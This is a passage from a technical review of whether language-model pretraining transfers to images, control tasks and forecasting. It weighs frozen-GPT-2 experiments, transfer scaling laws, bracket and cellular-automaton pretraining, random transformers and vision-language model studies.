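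Luo and Shen also treat memorizing random labels as evidence of transfer. On CIFAR-10, the text-trained GPT-2 learned 93.9 percent of the random labels, while a GPT-2 that started from random weights learned 34.2 percent. On Tiny ImageNet, however, the figures were 95.3 and 94.2 percent. That dataset should be harder to memorize, since it has twice as many training pictures and twenty times as many classes, so the 34.2 percent looks more like a stalled training run than a limit of networks not trained on text. With Qwen3 models of 8 and 14 billion weights, text training improved memorization by about 2 to 9 percentage points. Luo and Shen do not give those models' accuracy on correct labels.

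### Which layers can stay frozen

In another experiment, Luo and Shen trained only some of GPT-2's 24 blocks and froze the others at their text-trained values. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10. For random labels, the relevant measure is accuracy on the training images, because the labels follow no rule that the model could apply to new images.

| Blocks trained | Correct labels, test accuracy | Random labels, training accuracy |
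|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 87.1 | 93.9 |
| First 5 | 85.5 | 96.5 |
| First 2 | 82.6 | 90.1 |
| First only | 73.9 | 69.9 |
| Last 14 | not reported | 87.9 |
| Last only | not reported | 43.1 |

Freezing the last 19 blocks helped the network memorize random labels, but with correct labels it lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on CIFAR-100. For classification with correct labels, these results support only the claim that partial training does little harm, although Luo and Shen present it as often advantageous.

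Even so, it is notable that retraining five early blocks recovered nearly all the accuracy of full training. In the 2021 re-run, freezing every attention and feedforward layer lowered the smaller GPT-2's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 11 points. Luo and Shen suggest that the early layers hold general structure worth preserving, but this is hard to reconcile with an experiment that retrained those layers and froze the later ones. A simpler explanation is that the early blocks learned to convert patches into vectors that the later blocks could use. Testing whether the later blocks need text-pretrained weights would require freezing them at random values instead, a control that Luo and Shen do not report.

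Pang and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2023. They took a single block from LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, froze it, and attached it to the end of a vision transformer. A small trainable layer on each side of the block converted the vectors to the right length. They trained everything except the frozen block from scratch on ImageNet. Accuracy rose from 72.1 to 73.2 percent for their smallest vision transformer, from 80.1 to 80.7 for the middle one, and from 80.6 to 81.7 for the largest.

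Accuracy depended on the block's position. In shorter runs of 100 epochs, the middle-sized network scored 75.3 percent without the block, 75.8 with it at the end, and 72.7 with it at the beginning. Pang and colleagues inferred that language-model blocks suit high-level content better than raw visual patterns. They proposed that the block acts as a filter, strengthening the tokens that matter for the answer, such as those covering the main object.

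Their controls do not show that the gain depends on text. When they replaced the frozen block with a simple nonlinear step and kept the two small layers, accuracy was 80.4 percent, so half of the 0.6-point gain came from the extra trainable layers. They also tried a block with random initial weights, but they trained it along with the rest of the network, and it scored only 76.9. Training the LLaMA block this way also reduced accuracy, to 78.9, because the network overfitted. The random block may have done badly for the same reason, so the right comparison would have been a random block that stayed frozen.

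Pang and colleagues also varied the size of the language model, using the OPT family. Blocks from models with 1.3 billion weights or more raised accuracy slightly, while blocks from models with 125 or 350 million weights lowered it by almost four points. The smaller models' blocks made training unstable, so the team used a lower learning rate for them, which may explain some of the drop.

### Measuring transfer as data saved

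Gains in accuracy are hard to compare across tasks, because a two-point gain means something different at 60 percent than at 98. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) instead measures transfer in units of data. Its measure, effective data transferred, is how much more target data a model of the same size trained from scratch would need to match the pretrained one.

They pretrained models on English text, fine-tuned them on code in the programming language Python, and compared them with models trained only on Python. Over a wide range of model and dataset sizes, the results fitted the formula

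T = k · Fᵃ · Nᵇ

Here *T* is the effective data transferred and *F* is the amount of fine-tuning data, both in characters. *N* is the number of weights, excluding word vectors and position embeddings. The fitted values were k = 19,000, a = 0.18 and b = 0.38.

Take a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python:

T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 19,000 × 9.68 × 774 ≈ 142 million

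Without pretraining, the model would need about 142 million more characters of Python to do as well, so pretraining on text effectively multiplied its Python data by about 475. Hernandez and colleagues read a factor of roughly 1,000 off their measured curves for the same case, so the formula can be wrong by a factor of two.

Hernandez and colleagues tested whether Python already in the English text explained how well their larger models predicted Python before any fine-tuning, and found that most of the effect was transfer from English. They calculated that a share of 0.3 percent Python would be enough to explain the models' performance, then added that much to the text. If the same amount had already been there, the effective data should have doubled. It grew 4.5 times, which means that the original text contained much less Python.

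These values should not be applied to images, because Python is text and Python files contain English comments and names. Hernandez and colleagues also measured next-token prediction, not classification. To estimate the effective data for images, researchers would have to train networks from scratch on many different amounts of image data and find the amount at which they match the text-pretrained network. But Luo and Shen used each dataset at only one size.

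### Why the benefit should shrink, and when it reverses

The exponent *a* in the formula is well below 1, so the transferred data grows much more slowly than the fine-tuning data. Increasing the Python from 300,000 to 3 million characters raises *T* only from 142 million to 215 million, and the multiplier falls from 475 to about 73. Intuitively, text teaches some regularities that also hold in code, and a model with plenty of code can learn those from the code itself.

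*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a different formula:

loss = E + (G + A / pʳ) / fˢ

In this version, *p* is the number of pretraining tokens plus one, *f* is the number of fine-tuning examples, and the other letters are fitted constants. *E* is the loss that remains however much data there is. Without pretraining, *p* equals 1, so pretraining lowers the loss by A(1 − 1/pʳ) / fˢ, which approaches zero as *f* grows. But the formula implies that pretraining has the same effect as multiplying the fine-tuning data by a factor that is the same at every *f*, whereas in the formula of Hernandez and colleagues that factor falls as *f* grows.

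Neither formula can describe harm from pretraining if its constants are positive, but Hernandez and colleagues did observe harm. Their formula covers only cases with little data, which they define as at most a tenth of what a model needs to come within one percent of its best possible loss. With more data than that, small pretrained models ended up worse than small models trained from scratch. This happened, for example, to models with a million weights trained on more than 100 million characters of Python, and training on far more data did not close the gap.

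Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification. They think pretraining left the weights at a starting point from which further training could not fully recover. They had not tuned the training settings for this situation, and they say that better settings might have solved the problem or that large models might behave differently.

There is some evidence that the benefit of text also shrinks in image classification as the number of labelled images grows. In *Better Together*, Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on images and on separate text about the same classes. Averaged over nine image datasets, the text added 5.8 points with one labelled image per class, 4.5 with two and 2.7 with four. On a dataset of pet photographs, they estimated that one image was worth about 1,000 words of text, or about 230 when the image and text encoders had already learned to match images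 with captions. Text on unrelated subjects did not help. This is a different kind of transfer from the one in Luo and Shen's experiments, because the text described the classes the model had to recognize.

### Experiments with millions of pictures

Gupta and colleagues also initialized a vision transformer with the weights of BERT, a language model from 2018, and trained it on ImageNet. It did better than the same network trained from scratch, whether the BERT layers were frozen or trained along with the rest.

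Two teams went further in 2026 and got conflicting results. Both started from Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 600 million weights, and turned it into a network that processes images for a second language model. The scores are averages of how well the combined system answered questions about images and, in the second experiment, also how well it wrote captions.

*Penguin-VL* (Zhang, Ke and colleagues, 2026) compared two networks trained on about 24 million pictures. The one that started from text-trained weights averaged 34.6, and the one that started from random weights averaged 31.3. The text-trained start was 7 points better on mathematical problems with pictures and 5 points better on both charts and everyday scenes, but slightly worse on science diagrams.

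In *Let ViT Speak*, Fang, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained models on a billion captioned pictures, about forty times as many. This time the model that started from text-trained weights averaged 54.8, and the one that started from random weights averaged 56.0. The text-trained model trailed most at reading text within pictures, scoring 29.5 against 36.0 on one benchmark. This is surprising because the training task was to write captions, and knowing language should have helped. Fang and colleagues suspect that it hurt instead, because a network that already knows English can guess much of a caption from its earlier words and so learns less from the picture.

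The two results fit the idea that the benefit of text pretraining shrinks as the number of training images grows, and may eventually turn negative. The evidence is weak, though, because the experiments differed in more than the amount of data. Zhang and colleagues also trained their network to match the output of an existing vision network, and the two teams used different benchmarks. A proper test would train networks from both starting points with the same recipe on, say, 20 million, 200 million and a billion images.

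## What carries over: tests with random and synthetic pretraining

Text-trained weights sometimes help a network learn image tasks, for at least three possible reasons. Training on text may leave the weights at a scale that makes further training easy, whatever the text was about. It may teach general operations that image tasks also require, such as copying a token, comparing two tokens or looking something up by its position. Or it may teach facts about the world that help the network recognize a frog, such as that frogs are green and often sit near water.

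The three explanations predict different results when something else takes the place of the text.

| Replacement for text | If scale explains the gain | If general operations do | If knowledge does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights of the same scale | Same gain | Little gain | No gain |
| Nonsense with structure | Same gain | Much of the gain, if the structure requires the right operations | No gain |
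| The same nonsense, shuffled | Same gain | Little gain | No gain |
| Real text on other subjects | Same gain | Depends on the operations the text requires | Gain only if the text is about what the pictures show |

More than one explanation can be right, so the important measure is how much of the gain remains after each replacement. The 2021 control with matched statistics recovered most of the gain on some tasks and none on CIFAR-10.

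### A general operation in full

Several teams pretrain networks on strings of brackets. The strings mean nothing, but every bracket has to close, and the one that opened last closes first. To predict the closing bracket that comes after `( [ ] {`, a model needs to keep track of which brackets are still open.

| Symbol read | Brackets still open |
|---|---|
| ( | ( |
| [ | ( [ |
| ] | ( |
| { | ( { |
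| ( | ( { ( |
| ) | ( { |

The innermost bracket still open is {, so the answer is }. A model that matched the nearest opening bracket would get this wrong, because the last symbol has already closed that bracket.

English requires something similar. In "the dog that chased the cats was tired", the verb must agree with "dog", not the nearer "cats". A network that has learned to skip over completed pairs of brackets, without ever seeing a word, might therefore learn this part of grammar faster.

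### What random networks can already do

We need to know what a transformer can do without pretraining before we credit pretraining with teaching such operations. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze two-layer transformers at their random starting weights and trained only the token vectors, the position embeddings and the output layer. This is stricter than the 2021 set-up, which also trained the layer norms.

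One of their tasks is a lookup, usually called needle-in-a-haystack. The model reads pairs of markers and values, then one of the markers again, and has to give the matching value. For example, after reading "a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4 b", it should answer 2. The table shows median test accuracy in percent over ten runs. Width is the length of the vectors.

| Task | Random, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Random, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
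|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 100 | 100 | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| Addition modulo 199 | 100 | 100 | 1.3 | 97.2 |
| Ten-digit addition | 100 | 100 | 26.6 | 67.5 |
| Checking brackets | 100 | 92.3 | 87.3 | 100 |

The wide random network solved all four tasks. It used an orderly procedure on the lookup task. In the first layer, each value attends strongly to its own marker. In the second, the final marker attends strongly to the value that belongs to it.

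Random weights can do this because training can still adjust the token vectors to suit them. The share of attention one token gives another depends on the product xᵀMy, where *x* and *y* are the vectors of the two tokens and *M*, which is fixed here, combines the query and key matrices. Each vector has 1,024 numbers, so suitable pairs exist for almost any *M*.

Zhong and Andreas call this subspace selection. They propose that the trained vectors confine the computation to a few of the 1,024 dimensions, in which the random network already happens to perform the task. Their measurements support this only in part. In modular addition, ten directions accounted for 64 percent of the variation after the first layer of the random network and 22 percent in the fully trained one. But in the lookup task, ten directions accounted for 30 percent in the random network and 84 percent in the trained one.

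In a more direct test, random transformers had to imitate small target networks. Their error rose sharply as the targets' width grew from 12 to 32, which suggests that random networks contain only computations that need few dimensions.

Random networks are also poor at storing information. On a test of memorizing arbitrary associations, a random network learned 4.5 percent of them, while a fully trained one learned 80.5 percent. Even per trainable weight, the random network stored only a seventh as much. Random networks trained on simple children's stories produced largely grammatical sentences that made little sense. One with 10 million trainable weights predicted the stories about as well as a fully trained network with 0.7 million.

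In the 2021 experiment, the random network also learned to compare two strings of bits, though 40 times more slowly than the frozen language model. The language model's success on this task therefore doesn't show that text taught it to compare. Text could still make such operations easier to access, or teach operations too complex to occur by chance.

### Language models that start with nonsense

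In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the output of simple algorithms before training them on the target task. Some algorithms produced strings of brackets. Others copied, reversed or sorted a sequence, or removed its duplicates. One was a cellular automaton, a row of cells in which each cell changes by the same rule, based on its neighbors. The baseline was the same network trained only on the target task.

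The first experiments used tiny networks with two layers and a width of 16. The table gives the mean accuracy over ten runs with the kind of data that helped most on each task.

| Target task | No pretraining | Best procedural data | Same data, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 11.3 | 98.3 (brackets) | 10.3 |
| Five-digit addition | 59.1 | 87.8 (brackets) | 52.0 |
| Ten-digit addition, digits reversed | 76.4 | 91.1 (automaton) | 65.0 |
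| Sorting | 82.7 | 98.7 (brackets) | 69.9 |

Shuffling keeps the frequency of each symbol but destroys the rule, and the gain disappears. The lookup result is the most informative because Zhong and Andreas had also found that a fully trained network of this size almost always fails at the task. Since the network succeeds after pretraining on brackets, it is evidently large enough, and ordinary training usually fails to produce the solution.

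However, these are the best of 13 kinds of data, and many of the others did harm. The bracket data that raised lookup to 98 percent lowered reversed addition from 76 to 36 percent. This is some evidence against a hypothesis in Numendil's forum post, that all well-trained transformers occupy the same small region of possible weights and that most training is spent getting there. If that were true, good preparation for one task should be good preparation for the rest, but in these small networks it often was not.

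Jiang and colleagues tested the scale explanation by shuffling the pretrained weights within each layer, which preserves their sizes but not their arrangement. Accuracy fell to the baseline on every task except sorting, where part of the gain remained. Pretraining also concentrates attention on a few tokens, but forcing this concentration did not reproduce the gain on the lookup task.

In larger models the gains are smaller but still useful. With 2 million tokens of procedural data, a model of GPT-2's size needed only 55 percent of the usual web text to reach the same loss. A model with 1.3 billion weights improved in perplexity from 28.8 to 27.3 on web text and from 3.45 to 3.36 on code. (Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token. A value of 28 is equivalent to choosing among 28 equally likely tokens.)

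In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used a richer kind of meaningless data. A 12 by 12 grid of cells changes step by step, and a tiny random network computes each cell's next state from the current states of the cell and its eight neighbours. Each training sequence uses a new random network, so the model cannot memorize the rule and has to infer it from the earlier grids.

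Lee and colleagues trained models on 164 million tokens of such grids and then on ordinary text, tuning the learning rate separately for each method. Training on the grids first lowered perplexity on educational web pages by 4 percent for a model with 1.6 billion weights and by 6 percent for one with 3 billion. The larger model also reached the final perplexity of its counterpart trained without grids 1.6 times as fast. Gains on reasoning tests were mostly modest. The share of school mathematics problems that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6 to 37.9 percent.

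More surprisingly, the grids helped more than text did. Lee and colleagues gave another model 1.6 billion tokens of extra text instead of the grids, and it scored worse. This shows that a model can gain something from meaningless data that it does not get as quickly from text. The comparison doesn't establish that automata teach more than language, because both models then trained on 9 billion tokens of text, so the extra text mostly added to what the model would learn from text anyway.

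The inferred rule may be what matters. Some attention heads, which are units that work in parallel in an attention layer, find an earlier occurrence of the current token. This is the first step in copying what came after it. Models trained on the grids had 22 times as many of these heads as untrained models. Starting with weights that matched only simple statistics of trained weights helped less than training on the grids. Lee and colleagues also found transfer in the opposite direction, with training on text improving predictions of the automata.

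They mention a related 2025 experiment in which Bloem pretrained models on the output of random LSTMs, which amounts to running random programs. This pretraining also made later training faster.

The teams disagree about which layers hold the useful structure. Lee and colleagues found that the attention layers accounted for most of the gain, and that keeping the pretrained feedforward layers made results on web text worse. Jiang and colleagues found that the feedforward layers mattered more for web text and the attention layers more for pure code. The results may differ because the two teams pretrained on different artificial data. Still, the disagreement leaves the idea of a common set of operations rather vague, since it is unclear which part of the network would hold them.

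### Brackets before pictures

*Can You Learn to See Without Images?* by Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describes the experiment closest to transfer from text to images. They pretrained vision transformers on strings of 64 kinds of brackets, with half of the closing brackets hidden for the network to fill in. Each symbol had a fixed random vector, so the network could learn only through its attention and feedforward layers. They then discarded the symbol vectors, added an ordinary patch layer and trained the whole network on images.

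The brackets took up 1 percent of the training budget. For comparison, Shinnick and colleagues tried mimetic initialization, which involves no pretraining. It uses a formula to give the attention weights a diagonal pattern like one found in trained networks. The scores are test accuracies in percent.

| | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random start | 77.5 | 91.3 | 68.5 | 60.5 |
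| Mimetic initialization | 78.7 | 92.9 | 70.7 | 65.4 |
| Brackets | 79.2 | 92.8 | 72.0 | 66.5 |

A network pretrained on brackets could match the ordinary ImageNet result with 28 percent fewer training examples. Pretraining on an equal number of computer-generated fractal images helped less on ImageNet and lowered accuracy on the three smaller datasets, even though fractals, unlike brackets, are images.

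Averaged over all six datasets in the comparison, the formula alone added 2.7 points and the brackets added 3.4, which suggests that much of what the network gains from the brackets is very basic. This does not favour the scale explanation, because the formula sets a pattern as well as a scale. If the product of the query and key matrices is nearly diagonal, tokens with similar vectors give each other large shares of attention, which is a simple form of comparison.

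Further tests on CIFAR-100 separate the possible causes.

| Pretraining | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 68.5 |
| Brackets | 72.0 |
| Brackets that may close in any order | 70.1 |
| Brackets, then shuffled weights | 69.5 |
| Shuffled brackets | 67.2 |
| A string followed by its copy | 66.4 |

When Shinnick and colleagues shuffled the weights, 1.0 of the 3.5 points gained remained, so the scale of the weights may account for a little under a third of the gain. The rest depended on how the weights were arranged. Pretraining on copying did not help at all, although in Jiang and colleagues' small networks the attention layers from a copying task had raised lookup accuracy to 99 percent. An operation learned in pretraining can therefore help with one new task but not another.

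Most of the benefit came from the last third of the network. Accuracy was 71.7 percent when Shinnick and colleagues kept only the last four layers from the bracket stage, and 68.9 percent when they kept only the first four. This agrees with Luo and Shen's finding that GPT-2 could learn images well with its later text-trained blocks frozen, as long as the early blocks could adapt.

### Control tasks: random tokens beat Wikipedia

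Numendil argued, partly from experiments with simulated robots, that text and other data share an underlying structure. In *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Reid and colleagues (2022) tested whether language models can learn control tasks from recorded data. In one group of tasks, the recordings show simulated robots walking, running or hopping. The model receives the earlier states and actions and the total reward still to come, and predicts the next action. Models pretrained on Wikipedia did better than a transformer trained only on the recordings, and learned three to six times as fast.

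Takagi (2022), in *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality*, looked for the cause. The weights of pretrained models changed little during training on the robot tasks. A model pretrained on images did badly, perhaps partly because its gradients were too large. The model pretrained on language learned efficiently even without access to earlier steps, and Takagi suggested that pretraining had already given it something like context.

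A simpler explanation now looks more likely. *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Ross and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on 12 sets of recordings, with 20 runs each, and added two kinds of random data. Each token in the first kind was drawn independently from 100 possibilities, while the second kind came from a Markov chain, in which each token's probabilities depended on the previous token. Scores are scaled so that 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert.

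| Pretraining data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7 |
| Wikipedia | 69.9 |
| Independent random tokens | 71.3 |
| Markov chain | 73.6 |

By my rough calculation, the standard error of the baseline average is about 0.4 points, so the gain from Wikipedia is probably real. But pretraining on independent random tokens did at least as well, and the model cannot have learned facts or operations from them, because every token is equally likely at every step. Making each token depend on several earlier ones, as in language, did not improve on the simple chain.

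Wang, Ross and colleagues also pretrained a network without attention layers on independent random data, which raised its average score from 78.0 to 83.7. They suspect that pretraining makes later optimization smoother. They used the usual training settings, so better settings might produce the same gain without pretraining, as they did for parts of the 2021 results.

### Forecasting without the language model

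Sales figures, traffic and electricity use are sequences too, and several teams have built systems that use language models to forecast them. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) tested three of these systems, including OneFitsAll, which closely follows the 2021 recipe for freezing GPT-2. They made three simpler versions of each system by removing the language model, replacing it with a single attention layer, or replacing it with a single transformer block, and left the rest of the system unchanged.

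They compared the versions on 13 datasets with two measures of error, giving 26 comparisons per system. A simplified version had the lowest error in all 26 for Time-LLM, 22 for CALF and 19 for OneFitsAll. These counts overstate the case against language models, because each original competed with three simplified versions. If all four were equally good, a simplified one would win three quarters of the comparisons on average, or 19.5 out of 26. The OneFitsAll result therefore suggests that the language model didn't help, but not that it did harm.

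The cost was considerable, though. On a weather dataset, Time-LLM took 3,003 minutes to train, and the simplified versions took about two.

Tan and colleagues also ran CALF with random weights in place of GPT-2's, which isolates the effect of text pretraining. They concluded that pretraining helps very little, but in their table the result depended on whether the language model was trained further or frozen. When it was trained further, text-trained weights had the lower error in 7 of 16 comparisons and random weights in 9. When it was frozen, text-trained weights had the lower error in 14 of 16, mostly by small margins. In the 2021 re-run on pictures, text pretraining also gave frozen networks a consistent gain, which mostly vanished under full training.

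Language models might have an advantage when data is scarce, so Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison with a tenth of the data. CALF still did no better than its simplified versions. Time-LLM was best or tied for best in 8 of 14 comparisons, more than chance would give, but its scores came from the original publication, not a new run.

Scrambling the order of the input raised the systems' errors about as much without the language model as with it, so the language model was evidently not adding any special ability to handle sequences. But this is weak evidence about what models can learn from text, because attention has little chance to help with a task that a network can do well without any attention layer. An August 2026 survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, still describes the evidence on forecasting as mixed. It warns that removing a language model while also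 changing the preprocessing or the tuning budget tests a different system.

### Weighing the three explanations

How strongly a gain from text supports the idea of shared knowledge depends on a ratio:

P(gain | the text supplied useful knowledge) / P(gain | it supplied none)

Pretraining on strings of brackets added 1.7 points on ImageNet, while text pretraining in Luo and Shen's experiment added 2.3 points to a weaker GPT-2 baseline. A gain of about 2 points is therefore quite likely without any useful knowledge, so the ratio is close to 1 and the gain is weak evidence that knowledge carried over. Luo and Shen's random-label stage also helped, though it used real pictures.

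Knowledge probably does matter when the text describes what the pictures show. In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, text about the classes raised accuracy, but unrelated text did not. But Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, trace the ability to reason about a picture mainly to code, mathematics and academic writing, which suggests that this ability comes more from practice in reasoning than from descriptions of visible things.

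Scale and smoother training seem enough to explain the results on the control tasks. They explain less of the gain on images, where shuffling the weights removed most of the benefit of pretraining on brackets, and shuffling the strings removed all of it.

General operations are therefore the best remaining explanation for a good part of the gain on pictures, but the argument is indirect. Pretraining on brackets can help a network learn pictures, and text probably teaches some of the same operations, but text may help for a different reason. Testing this would require pretraining the same vision network on equal amounts of text, shuffled text and brackets, and tuning each version separately. None of these teams ran that test.

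The shared computation may also be simple. Setting the attention weights by formula provided about 80 percent of the average gain from pretraining on brackets, and random networks can perform simple lookups and comparisons if they are wide enough. If pretraining on text mainly supplies such operations, that would help explain why its benefit seems to shrink as the image data grows.

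## Text models connected to a vision encoder

In the experiments so far, the language model's own layers had to learn to process pictures. Most vision-language models avoid this because their developers connect the language model to a vision encoder, usually one already trained on pictures. A good score from such a system can show whether the model can apply what it learned from text to the contents of a picture, but it is little evidence that a model can learn vision from text.

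### How the parts fit together

*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) describes the usual design. The encoder, often a vision transformer, turns a picture into a list of vectors. A small connector, or projector, converts each vector to the length the language model takes as input. The language model processes the converted vectors like tokens at the start of a text and writes its answer after them.

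Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, used the simplest possible projector, a single matrix *W*:

tᵢ = W vᵢ

One of their encoders was CLIP, which had learned to match pictures with captions. It gives 144 vectors *vᵢ* of 3,072 numbers each. The language model, GPT-J, has 6 billion weights and takes vectors of 4,096 numbers, so *W* has 4,096 × 3,072, or about 12.6 million, weights. Merullo and colleagues froze everything else and trained *W* on captioned pictures to maximize

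log p(caption | picture) = Σₗ log p(yₗ | t₁, …, t₁₄₄, y₁, …, yₗ₋₁)

where *yₗ* is the *l*-th token of the caption. The training signal passes back through the frozen language model and adjusts *W* until the converted vectors lead the model to write the right words. A matrix can rotate and stretch vectors, but it cannot work out that something small, furry and bushy-tailed is a squirrel. The encoder has to supply that information in a form the language model can already use, so the method also tests how similar the two networks' internal representations are.

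### Early systems

The approach dates from 2021, the same year as the frozen GPT-2 experiment. In *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) froze a 7-billion-weight language model and trained an encoder from scratch on three million captioned pictures. They then asked the system questions about new pictures, with either no worked examples or four. The scores are accuracies in percent.

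| | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen language model | 29.5 | 38.2 |
| Same, with blacked-out pictures | 26.2 | 33.3 |
| Language model trained further on captions | 24.0 | 29.2 |
| Whole system trained from scratch | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The last row is weak evidence for text pretraining because that system was trained only on captions and had no chance to learn what a question is. The second row is more informative because it shows that access to the picture added only 3.3 points without examples and 4.9 with four, so most of the score came from plausible guesses.

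The system could sometimes combine a picture with a fact from text. In one hand-picked example, it was shown an aeroplane and asked who invented it, and it named the Wright brothers. It could not have learned this from its training captions, because their publishers had replaced names with general words such as "person". On a benchmark of questions that need outside knowledge, the system scored 12.6 percent after four examples, and a version with a much smaller language model scored 6.6 percent.

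Merullo and colleagues compared vision encoders trained with different amounts of language supervision. They counted how often the caption named the right animal, and separately tested question answering after four examples.

| Encoder | What it learned from | Animal named correctly | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Pictures with captions | 59 | 40.3 |
| NF-ResNet-50 | Pictures with class labels | 43 | 39.2 |
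| BEiT | Pictures only | 13 | 31.7 |
| NF-ResNet-50, random weights | Nothing | 0.4 | 37.4 |
| No picture | | | 37.0 |

With BEiT, the language model usually named the wrong animal, but its mistakes were about as close to the right answer as those it made with CLIP. BEiT apparently passed on general properties rather than the categories that words name. On questions about pictures, the language model did worse with BEiT than with no picture. When Merullo and colleagues used a version of BEiT that had also learned to classify pictures, the language model's captions became about as good as those it wrote with CLIP. Text models therefore seem to take up vision easily partly because some encoders have already learned to sort images by human labels.

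### Drawing through code

A text-only model can also produce pictures without an encoder, by writing a program that draws them. In *A Vision Check-up for Language Models*, Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and a text-only version of GPT-4 to draw shapes, objects and scenes this way. The models could draw a row of bicycles and a birthday cake shaped like a car, but they had trouble with textures, exact shapes and digits.

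The models were much worse at recognizing drawings than at producing them. Sharma and colleagues had people draw in a simple paint program, which recorded each drawing as code, and asked the models to choose the right description from five. GPT-4 was right on 23 percent of the objects and 21 percent of the scenes, where guessing would give 20 percent. GPT-3.5 did better on scenes, with 38 percent. A person who can draw a bicycle can nearly always recognize one, but these models failed to recognize things they could draw well.

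The text models' drawings contained useful visual information. Sharma and colleagues trained a vision network on 1.3 million images made by blending 80,000 of these drawings, then trained a linear classifier on the network's output to sort ImageNet photographs. The classifier reached 36.2 percent accuracy, compared with 4.4 percent when the network was untrained, 23.9 percent when it was trained on fractals and 55.6 percent when it was trained on real photographs. Training the network on images from a collection of graphics programs written by people gave 44.8 percent, and adding the models' drawings raised this to 46.0 percent.

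This is good evidence that text carries information about how things look. But the training text includes code, and Sharma and colleagues note that code on the internet often has comments and names that indicate what it draws. A model could learn to draw a bicycle from programs that draw bicycles, without working out its shape from scattered descriptions of wheels and handlebars.

Models now draw far better. In *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?*, Zhou, Ban and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 200 descriptions to draw in code and checked each result for the requested objects, counts and positions. Astra satisfied 83.0 percent of the checks without seeing its canvas and 85.6 percent when it could look. OpenAI's image generator GPT-image-1 satisfied 68.8 percent, and its successor satisfied 90.7 percent. Astra's drawings were still unrealistic, and a judging model preferred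 its pictures of people to GPT-image-1's only 6 percent of the time. The results show that a model can plan a picture in code almost as well without seeing the canvas, but because Astra's training included pictures, they aren't evidence of what a model can learn from text alone.

### Which text helps with pictures

*Learning to See Before Seeing* is the most thorough study of how a language model's text training affects its later use of images. The team, from Meta and Oxford, trained over 100 language models from scratch, which took 500,000 GPU-hours. The models had between 340 million and 13 billion parameters, and most had 3 billion and were trained on 30 billion tokens.

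Each model then went through the same two steps. The team first trained a projector between the language model and a frozen encoder on a million captioned pictures. They then fine-tuned the system on 3.5 million instructions, 2 million of them with pictures. Since every system got the same encoder and picture data, differences in scores should come from the text used to train the language models. The team tested the systems on 16 benchmarks in four groups.

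| Group | What the questions require |
|---|---|
| General | Recognizing everyday things, with some common sense |
| Knowledge | Science and mathematics problems with pictures |
| Text and charts | Reading words and data in a picture |
| Vision-centric | Counting, judging depth and position, visual puzzles |

Performance generally improved with more training text and larger models, but unevenly. Performance on reading text and charts depended much more on model size than on the amount of training text. On vision-centric questions, small models soon stopped improving with more text, while the largest continued to improve.

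The team next trained 16 models, each on a single source such as code, law, literature, food or general web pages. The models that did best on vision-centric questions were trained on text full of either reasoning (code, mathematics, academic writing) or visual description (the arts, food). The model trained on web pages did best on the general group of questions and on those about text and charts.

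To separate reasoning from description, the team had a language model label passages from a pool of 300 billion tokens, then varied the share of each type. Scores rose as the share of reasoning text grew to 75 percent. Descriptive text helped at first, but its benefit soon levelled off. Of the 30 mixtures searched, the one with 60 percent reasoning and 15 percent visual text had the highest average score, 32.7 percent.

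That recipe is only approximate. The worst of the 30 mixtures scored 30.7, two points below the best, and several others scored within 0.2 points of the best. Each mixture was run only once, with the same random seed, so small differences in rank may be due to chance.

The team then looked for a practical training mixture that would also work well for language. They started from a mixture that favoured language, with 50 percent web pages, 20 percent code, 20 percent literature and 5 percent mathematics. The best compromise had 40 percent web pages, 35 percent code, 10 percent mathematics and 2 percent literature. In models with 3 billion weights, switching to this mixture raised the average score on picture questions from 32.4 to 33.3 percent and lowered accuracy on language tests from 53.0 to 52.7 percent.

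### Perception and reasoning

The team concluded that training on text separately improves a model's ability to reason about images and, to a lesser extent, its ability to perceive them. The reasoning ability grows with training on code, mathematics and academic text. The perceptual benefit comes from varied text and depends more on the encoder and on later training with images.

Part of their evidence is that, across 105 models, scores on the general group correlated with scores on text and charts (rank correlation 0.37), and knowledge scores correlated with vision-centric ones (0.33). Correlations between groups from different pairs were near zero or slightly negative. The team treats the first pair as mostly perception and the second as mostly reasoning, which they admit is a simplification. Counting objects and judging depth, for instance, are not obviously reasoning. The correlations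 within each pair are also low enough to leave most of the variation unexplained.

Repeating the experiment with other encoders provides better evidence. The default encoder had learned from captions, so it might have favoured certain kinds of text. With two encoders trained only on pictures, more reasoning text still improved scores on the reasoning-heavy tests. Perception scores followed no common pattern.

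Removing the perception exercises from the picture training did the most damage to the general group and to text and charts, while removing the reasoning exercises did little damage anywhere. This fits the idea that reasoning came from text and perception from pictures. But there were 1.8 million perception exercises and 0.6 million reasoning exercises, so the first removal was three times as large.

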